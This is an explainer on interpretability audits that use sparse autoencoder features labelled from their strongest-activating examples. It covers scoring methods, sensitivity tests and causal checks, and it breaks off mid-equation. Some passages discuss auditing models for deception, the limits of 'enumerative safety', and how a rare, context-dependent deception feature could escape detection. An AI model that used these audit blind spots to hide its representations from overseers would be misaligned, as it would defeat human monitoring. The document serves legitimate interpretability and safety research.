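# Strongest-activating examples and the causal role of learned features in interpretability audits

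## Features, labels and the three claims an audit can make

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. One widely used method breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of *features*. A feature is a learned direction in that activity, with a number for how active it is on each piece of text. Researchers find the texts on which a feature is most active, called its *strongest-activating examples*. A person or another model then summarises these texts in a few words, which become the feature's *label*. Auditors, who check a model for deception and other unwanted behaviour, can use the labels to describe its internal activity.

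Such an audit relies heavily on two inferences. The auditor infers what a feature makes the model do from a label that describes when the feature is active, and concludes that the model lacks a concept if a search through the labels turns up no match. The question is how often each inference holds and what further evidence an auditor needs before relying on it.

### Tokens, activations and neurons

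A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses a stack of layers to compute long lists of numbers called *activations*. Each layer takes in a running list called the *residual stream* and adds its result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns this list into a probability for every possible next token.

The layers contain *neurons*, units that each have one number per token. Trying to understand a network by asking what each neuron responds to often works poorly, because a neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several things with no apparent connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

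The usual explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it began to store the extra ones as well, at overlapping angles. Overlap makes activity in one feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors.

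If a language model does the same, each concept is a direction across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Reading neurons one at a time would then not isolate the concepts. Researchers would instead need to recover the directions after training, a problem known as sparse dictionary learning.

Some researchers no longer accept this story. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-or-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes much further and argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic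 evidence for superposition in image models. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of a learned dictionary.

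These results weaken the case for training dictionaries at all. They do much less to settle how useful a label is, because a neuron labelled by the contexts in which it fires needs a separate test of its effect, just as a feature does. Some newer audit tools don't use features. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to turn its activations directly into prose. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise dictionaries, has moved its main focus away from breaking models into components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Dictionaries are still used, however. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies them to the residual stream after every layer of three models.

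### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for learning such a dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while leaving the language model itself alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. Lightly relabelled, their equations are as follows. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one token. The *encoder* computes how active feature $i$ is:

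$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. The product $e_i \cdot x$ is large when the activations point in that direction, the learned offset $b_i$ acts as a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature "fires" when $f_i(x)$ is above zero.

The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that fired:

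$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each active feature contributes its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by how active it is, and $c$ is a constant. The full set of features is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

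The term on the left is the reconstruction error. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by $\lambda$. A dictionary has many more features than $x$ has numbers, so without a penalty there would be endless ways to add features up to the same $x$. The penalty favours the ones that use few features. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and stretch every $d_i$ to compensate, making the penalty almost zero.

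The penalty also pushes the values of active features below what the best reconstruction would need. Many newer SAEs therefore drop it and keep only the $k$ most active features at each token, a design called TopK. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the loss as reconstruction plus a sparsity term.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor therefore has far fewer features to read for each token, which explains the method's appeal.

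### Reading side and writing side

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions, $e_i$ and $d_i$. The encoder direction $e_i$ is the reading side, which determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is the writing side, which determines what the feature then adds to the residual stream. Strongest-activating examples are evidence about the reading side, but they don't measure what changes downstream.

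The number of features that count as having a causal effect depends heavily on the encoder. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a trained encoder with a random one and kept the trained decoder. Nearly all of the roughly 16,000 features then fired, and the number counted as having a causal effect rose from 328 to 3,040. The trained encoder had mostly kept features from firing.

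A learned feature's direction can match a concept even though the feature never fires for it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model in which the true features were known, and looked at pairs of concepts stored on the same line in opposite directions. Suppose a learned feature points towards concept A. Its decoder direction also lies exactly along the line for concept B, so B counts as found too under a similarity score that ignores sign. But when B is present, $e_i \cdot x$ is negative, ReLU returns zero, and the feature doesn't fire. Switching it off therefore has no effect on B, while pushing along its direction with the right sign steers the model's output for B very precisely. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features failed to fire for their concept in this sort of way. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 failed to fire, mostly because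 features were competing for the TopK places. Those counts come from the toy model. In a real SAE for GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, Bal found one such case among seven matched features, which is too few to estimate a rate from.

The loss includes $x$ and $\hat{x}$ but nothing the network computes after them. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder or decoder to match what the later layers compute, except to the extent that a good copy of $x$ happens to do so. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the features could in theory reflect structure in the training text alone, with no relevance to the network's function.

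In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by training some SAEs on GPT-2 small in the standard way and others to preserve the model's final output probabilities. At about the same loss of performance, the standard SAE needed 69 active features per token and the output-trained one needed 28. So a good part of the standard dictionary represented things that matter little to the model's predictions. However, the output-trained SAE's substitute activations may produce the right output through computations the original model doesn't use. A third version, which also had to match the activations at later layers, needed 37 features and stayed closer to the original computations, but this training method is not standard.

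The standard loss does not include a feature's downstream effects. Bricken and colleagues argue that this is useful, because any sensible effects found after training are then independent evidence that the feature is real. This is a good argument, but it only helps with features whose effects someone has measured.

### Detection, cause and absence

People use labels to support three different claims.

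A *detection claim* is the claim that a feature fires when X is present. It covers both *specificity*, meaning that X is present when the feature fires, and *sensitivity*, meaning that the feature fires when X is present. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The feature is less sensitive than it is specific, since it misses some common pieces of Arabic text that other features pick up.

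A *causal claim* holds that the feature makes the model do Y. It concerns the feature's *causal role*, meaning what changes in the model's output when the feature's activation changes. Three methods bear on it:

- *Ablation* sets a feature's activation to zero and measures the change in the output.
- *Attribution* uses gradients to make a fast linear estimate of what ablation would do.
- *Steering* raises or lowers a feature's activation artificially, after which the researcher reads what the model writes.

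The Arabic feature also passes this test. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and holding it at its maximum after a string of ordinary numbers changed what the model wrote next, in line with the label. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their detailed examples for being easy to analyse.

An invented feature labelled "apologies" shows how the detection claim can be true while the causal claim is false. All its strongest examples contain the word "sorry", and on fresh text it fires on nearly every "sorry" and almost nowhere else. An auditor finds it in a customer-service model and concludes that it makes the model apologise. She then ablates it across a thousand replies to complaints, and the model apologises as often as before. The feature fires on the word "sorry" after the model has written it, and its decoder direction $d_i$ raises the probability of "for"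 and "about", the words that tend to come next. Let $u$ be the direction in the residual stream that makes "sorry" more likely as the next token. The feature's direct effect on "sorry" is $f_i(x)$ times $d_i \cdot u$. If $d_i \cdot u$ is close to zero, the feature can fire strongly without producing an apology. The label accurately described $e_i$, but the auditor used it as a claim about $d_i$.

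*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in Google's Gemma 2 that behave this way. One activates strongly on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no meaningful effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The other, in a later layer, steered the model into coherent sentences about hair, but none of the tokens that most activated it matched the hair-related words it promoted.

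An *absence claim* is a claim that the model has no concept Z. Supporting such claims is the most ambitious use of a dictionary and one of the original reasons for wanting one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "enumerative safety" for the hope that a complete list of a model's features would provide a guarantee against behaviours such as deception. How close a search comes to this depends on two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature in the dictionary, and dictionaries do have gaps. The *detection rate* is the probability that the audit finds a concept if the model has it. A feature with a misleading label counts towards coverage, but a search by label can miss it.

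Even a perfect list of a model's features might not show whether the model deceives. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. When Elhage and colleagues earlier proposed listing every feature, they did not expect the final claim to be that "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature", because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. They suggested claiming instead that no deception feature takes part in certain specified circuits, which are chains of computation inside the model. To support that claim, an auditor would have to find every deception feature and measure the causal role of each.

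## How features are labelled from their strongest examples

Most feature labels come from a procedure that OpenAI researchers first developed for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 texts on which the neuron fired strongly and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then predicted, from the description alone, the neuron's activation on each token of a set of test texts. Descriptions scored higher when these predictions were closer to the true activations.

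Most descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of those were not very interesting. But neurons are often polysemantic, so a short description may not exist. SAE features looked easier to describe, and within months both *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Bricken and colleagues used automated labels and scores to argue that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, then built an open-source version cheap enough to label whole dictionaries. Many of the resulting labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

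### From a corpus to a label

The researcher first runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and records how active each feature is on every token. The choice of text matters because a feature that never fires on it gets no examples. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of general text through a Gemma 2 model, in chunks of 256 tokens, about 15% of the features in an average layer of the larger dictionary never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from public datasets that contain none of the human-and-assistant dialogue used to finetune Claude. They warned that these examples may not clearly show features specific to such dialogue, which is a drawback when auditing an assistant.

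The next step is to choose which examples to show. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most, because they had found that these helped GPT-4 more than random texts did. Later pipelines often add weaker examples. Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

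Paulo and colleagues found that labels made only from a feature's strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the feature was inactive, but missed more of its weaker activity than labels made from examples across the whole range of activation. Some of the latter, however, were too broad to be informative.

The explainer, usually a language model, then gets the examples with the active tokens marked. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, illustrated this in 2024 with three snippets whose marked words were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader would probably label the feature something like "idioms". Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Because the snippets are short, the pipeline probably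 gives poor descriptions of features that depend on longer passages.

This basic procedure doesn't involve changing the feature's activation. Some versions do give the explainer a list of the tokens that the decoder direction directly promotes. When EleutherAI tried adding this and other extra information, the scores didn't improve much. But those scores only measured how well a label predicted when the feature fired, so they could easily have missed whether the labels described the feature's effects better.

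### What each score rewards

Bills and colleagues' main score is called *simulation*. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ for the value the scoring model guesses from the label. The score is the correlation between the two over all the tokens in the test texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

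The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the true activations, even if they are all too high or too low. Neurons rarely fire on random text, so the researchers often tested on a mixture of the strongest texts and random ones. Guesses on this mixture get credit for telling the two kinds of text apart, even if they are poor at predicting which tokens activate the neuron.

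They also proposed an *ablation score*, which takes the model's output into account. They replaced the neuron's activations with GPT-4's guesses and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from normal. Call that distance $D_{\text{guess}}$, and let $D_{\text{mean}}$ be the distance when the neuron always takes its average value. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{guess}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{mean}}]}$$

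The ablation score equals 1 if the guessed activations leave the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. Computing it took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. Even the ablation score doesn't test whether a label describes an effect, because a label that perfectly predicted when a neuron fires would score 1 without mentioning anything the neuron does.

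Paulo and colleagues instead test a label with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scoring model reads a label and a text and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. Results are usually summarised as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on positive items and the accuracy on negative items. Detection mainly tests whether the label names the right kind of context, while fuzzing tests whether it names the right tokens. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can therefore score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

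Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with ratings by people, who judged on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. They also estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 texts, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three methods. The fourth method, *embedding*, uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each text.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
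|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about $50 |

Fuzzing probably caught on because it agreed best with people and cost about a fifth as much as simulation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, an October 2026 paper, uses a variant in which the scorer guesses which activation range each text came from.

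The result depends heavily on the inactive texts in the test. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but in a detection test it would fit every activating text and almost none of the random inactive ones, since few random texts contain the word. Its balanced accuracy would be close to 1. If every inactive text contained "stop" in some other phrase, the same label would score 0.5, no better than guessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive texts, which activate a feature with a similar decoder direction.

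### Scoring the examples directly

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer described the pattern badly. To separate the two, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested features without labels in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. In their *intruder detection* test, a person or a model sees four texts on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

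Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% when the four activating texts came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.83 with theirs. They also tried a version that needs less compute, which checks whether the activating texts cluster together in a small embedding model. Its scores agreed with the human scores about as well as a language model's did in their main comparison, but only after they finetuned the embedding model for the task.

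These results suggest that most features respond to something people can recognise, at least in that model. They are less useful to an auditor who searches a dictionary by label, because a feature can easily pass the intruder test and still have a label that a search for "deception" would miss.

### The case for trusting the strongest examples

The best-known defence of labelling features from their strongest examples is Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature they showcased, they gave examples and also tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

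Claude 3 Opus compared each feature's description with about 1,000 texts on which the feature fired. It scored each match from 0, if the description was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the words that activated the feature. The strongest activations of the feature described as "Golden Gate Bridge" were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. For this feature and three others (brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure), Claude judged all the strongly activating texts to be highly consistent with the description. Scores fell as the activations got weaker.

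The researchers chose those four features because they were easy to interpret, which made the automatic ratings more reliable, and said the four were not representative. They also tested random features and found them more specific than random neurons on the same scale. That supports using features over neurons, but an auditor can't use it to work out how often a randomly chosen label is right.

The test also measures only specificity, because it used only texts on which the feature fired. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example they showed.

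They gave two reasons not to worry much about the weak activations: very weak ones are probably not especially meaningful, and the largest activations have the most impact on what the model does. The second reason holds because a feature's direct effect on a word, as in the "apologies" example, is $f_i(x)$ times $d_i \cdot u$, so ten times the activation gives ten times the direct effect. Someone who can only read a few examples should therefore start with the strongest.

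This is a good argument about a single firing of a single feature, but it doesn't apply much more broadly. Weak firings can matter more in total than strong ones if they are common enough, since fifty firings at strength 1 add more to the residual stream than one firing at strength 10. The argument also doesn't establish which of several active features matters most, because $d_i \cdot u$ differs between features and can be close to zero. For example, when Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects when ablated. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the top five by effect but 70th by activation. Across that prompt and another one, the correlation between activation and ablation effect was just 0.12.

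The steering results are stronger evidence for the labels. When the researchers held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature using only texts that activated it, but steered it in a conversation where it was inactive. This match between label and effect would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated.

They ran more checks on their code-error feature. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. They stated that these tests showed only what the feature responds to, and that they needed different experiments to show that it controls behaviour.

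So the researchers steered the feature, and when they set it to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced. After a small change to the prompt, it also rewrote the code without the bug, although the researchers noted that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

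At the time, Templeton and colleagues had seen no evidence of features whose effects differed from what their activations suggested. But they picked their examples by hand, and most of their steering set features to values well outside their normal range. Such steering shows that these features can push the model's output in the way their labels suggest. Finding out what a feature normally contributes requires changing it where it is already active.

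### What a high score certifies

A high score is evidence that a label helps predict when a feature fires on texts like those in the test. The score is hard to interpret, because the way a test is built can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software that builds these tests marks an average of 1.9 tokens in activating texts and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number that inactive texts get, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

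Chen found no sign that those models were counting marks, and removing the cue left the score of the one model he retested about the same. A separate test used passages cut at random points, so that the feature's peak could fall anywhere in them. A model's guesses had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it had the right label, and 0.01 when it had a label from another feature. So labels do carry information, and Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score on the same test.

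Balanced accuracy also doesn't reflect how rarely features fire. Suppose a feature fires in one text out of 10,000, and a scorer using its label is right on 90% of activating texts and 90% of inactive ones. The balanced accuracy is 0.9, but in 10,000 ordinary texts the scorer would wrongly predict that the feature fires in about 1,000. Unless the scorer misapplied the label in most of those cases, the label describes something far more common than what the feature responds to, and the feature has very low sensitivity, meaning it fires in few of the texts that fit the label.

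Crowdsourced evaluations of labels are unreliable because they typically look only at the inputs that activate a feature most, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues in *Beyond Top Activations*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels from the best-scoring 0.6% of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their labels predicted they would, and the labels missed half of the cases where the neurons did fire.

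None of these scores establishes a feature's causal role. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or keep count of sentences. Its strongest examples, label and simulation score would be the same in either case. Templeton and colleagues warn in their appendix that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. Such mismatches may well be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that what a feature responds to and what it promotes differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features whose inputs and outputs they could both describe reliably. Paulo and colleagues added a separate score, based on intervening on the feature, to test descriptions of its effects.

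## What the strongest examples leave out about when a feature fires

A label made from a feature's strongest examples can be wrong about the feature's inputs as well as its effects. The examples come from one corpus and the top of the activation range, and the feature fired on every one. An explainer can summarise them perfectly and still poorly describe when the feature fires on other text.

### One neuron, four corpora

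*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed how much a neuron's strongest examples depend on the corpus. BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers instead of continuing it. It adds a special token to the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final activations to represent the whole sentence. For each neuron that produces those activations, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that activated it most in each of four datasets: Quora question pairs, the question-answering dataset QNLI, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern the sentences shared.

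The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets, or an average of about 3.2 of the four sets for each neuron. The pattern often changed with the dataset, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Someone who used only Wikipedia could have confidently given a neuron a different label from someone who used only books.

The annotators found a pattern in only 14% of sets of random sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But when the researchers replaced the neurons with random directions in BERT's activations, the annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of sentences in any one corpus. BERT tends to place similar sentences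 close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will often resemble each other, and which sentences those are depends on the corpus.

The problem is probably less severe for SAE features. A BERT neuron takes some value on every sentence, while a feature is zero on most tokens, so a second pattern is less likely to turn up in another corpus. Still, Paulo and colleagues' results on features that never fire show that whether a feature gets any examples can depend on the corpus. Repeating the labelling on a second corpus is a fairly easy check. For an audit of an assistant, that corpus should include conversations like the ones the assistant has.

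### The rest of the activation range

Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a corpus, ten times at activation 10 and 990 times at activation 1. The ten strongest firings add up to 100 out of a total of 1,090, so the top 1% of firings supply only about 9% of the feature's total activation. An explanation based only on the texts with the ten strongest firings leaves out the firings that supply the other 91%.

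This matters only if weak firings mean something different from strong ones. Many researchers suspect that they mean very little. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that overlapping directions produce faint activity in features whose concepts are absent, and Templeton and colleagues thought very weak activations were probably not especially meaningful. An interpretability score described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread fits this view. It weights each example by the feature's activation divided by the feature's maximum, so strong firings count for more. This is sensible if weak firings are noise, but if they have their own meaning, the score will mostly miss it.

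Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested the idea on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 validation images. Then they calculated how much of each neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most.

| Most activating images included | Share of the neuron's total impact |
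|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Some popular labelling methods for image neurons use only the top 15 or 100 images, so their labels are based on images that account for at most about 1.5% of what an average neuron does. There is still a case for starting with the strongest examples, because each of the top 100 images in the table had about 7.6 times the impact of an average image. Their combined share is small because there are so many more images in the rest of the range.

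The weaker activations were often meaningful too. One neuron in a late layer responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to birds throughout, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths. A label made from the top images would miss the first neuron's response to dog-like animals and would be too narrow for the second neuron.

The percentages shouldn't be carried over to SAE features. Image neurons are active on far more inputs than a sparse feature, and dictionaries exist partly to separate concepts such as snow and dogs into different features. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to a broader range of inputs as its activations weakened. So the noise view looks too strong as a general rule, and pipelines that sample from the whole activation range are safer for an auditor than ones that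 use only the strongest activations.

### Similar texts on which the feature stays silent

Sampling the whole range still yields only texts on which the feature fired. To estimate sensitivity, a researcher also needs texts on which it should have fired but didn't. In earlier tests, including those in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers started from a label and wrote or searched for texts that fit it. If a feature doesn't fire on those texts, the test can't show whether the label is too broad or the feature is insensitive.

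Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by leaving the label out. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activated it, including the ten strongest available, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated label, and the new texts activated the feature less often, which they attributed to the labels being too general.

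The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Most of the features tested scored well. But 82 of the 1,347 features whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To rule out badly written texts as the cause, annotators took 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and compared them with that feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples.

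The test that found poor sensitivity in only about 6% of well-labelled features left out the features most likely to cause trouble. To be included, a feature had to supply 15 examples from two million tokens of text, and nearly all of those examples had to keep activating it after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side of the peak. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met both conditions. The rest were too rare or too dependent on longer context, and a feature for deceiving a user could easily be both.

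Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in seven SAE designs at smaller sizes. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" fires in place of a general one such as "maths". An auditor who moves to a larger dictionary for its finer concepts should therefore expect the average feature to miss more of the texts that resemble its own examples.

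In a TopK SAE, competing features can also push a feature out of the top $k$ even when the evidence for it is nearly unchanged. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens by paraphrasing sentences and checking whether the features active on the original stayed active. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 at three dictionary sizes, average sensitivity for rare features was 0.645 at $k=32$, 0.591 at $k=64$ and 0.497 at $k=128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would tend to favor one with less sensitive rare features.

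The reason seems to be that scores near the cutoff get closer together as $k$ rises. At $k=128$, the gap between the lowest-scoring feature included and the highest-scoring one excluded was below 0.01 for 54% of the test inputs, compared with 10% at $k=32$. One rare feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Among all active features, those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it only 0.6%. This is some of the better evidence for treating weak firings as noise, at least when they are barely above the cutoff.

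These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that average sensitivity rose when SAEs had more active features per token. The two studies averaged over different sets of features and used different kinds of test text. A larger $k$ also adds weak firings, which are the most likely to disappear in a paraphrase, so the average can fall even if a feature's strong firings are as stable as before.

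The GPT-2 numbers may also differ from the failure rates in an ordinary audit. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence before applying the SAE, whereas auditors usually apply it token by token. Their "rare" features were active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which isn't very rare, and they left out anything rarer because the estimates would have been unstable. They also tried a training method that rewards features for keeping their rank under paraphrase. It raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on new sentences but didn't help in Gemma 2 9B.

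### Words that stand in for a concept

A feature that stops firing when a text is paraphrased may still be working correctly. If it responds to a particular word, it should stop firing when the paraphrase removes that word. It is a mistake to name such a feature after a concept that only tends to appear alongside the word.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for this mistake in features that researchers associate with reasoning. Like several earlier studies, they selected features by comparing each one's activation on worked-out reasoning with its activation on ordinary web text, rather than from their strongest examples. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference. This method has much the same problem as using strongest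 examples, since text that contains reasoning also contains a lot of "wait", "therefore" and "let us".

For each feature, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage, and classified each feature by the largest effect. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded. In the 14 combinations that the main text reports in detail, which include 1,400 candidate features, the counts were:

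| Response to the inserted words | Features |
|---|---|
| Large | 614 |
| Medium | 167 |
| Small | 255 |
| Negligible | 364 |

The researchers then examined 248 of the 364 features that had barely responded. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and wrote texts to separate that pattern from reasoning. Some had the style of reasoning without the substance, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with "Okay, the biggest issue". Others were paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples. A text with only the style of reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning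 feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning are

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

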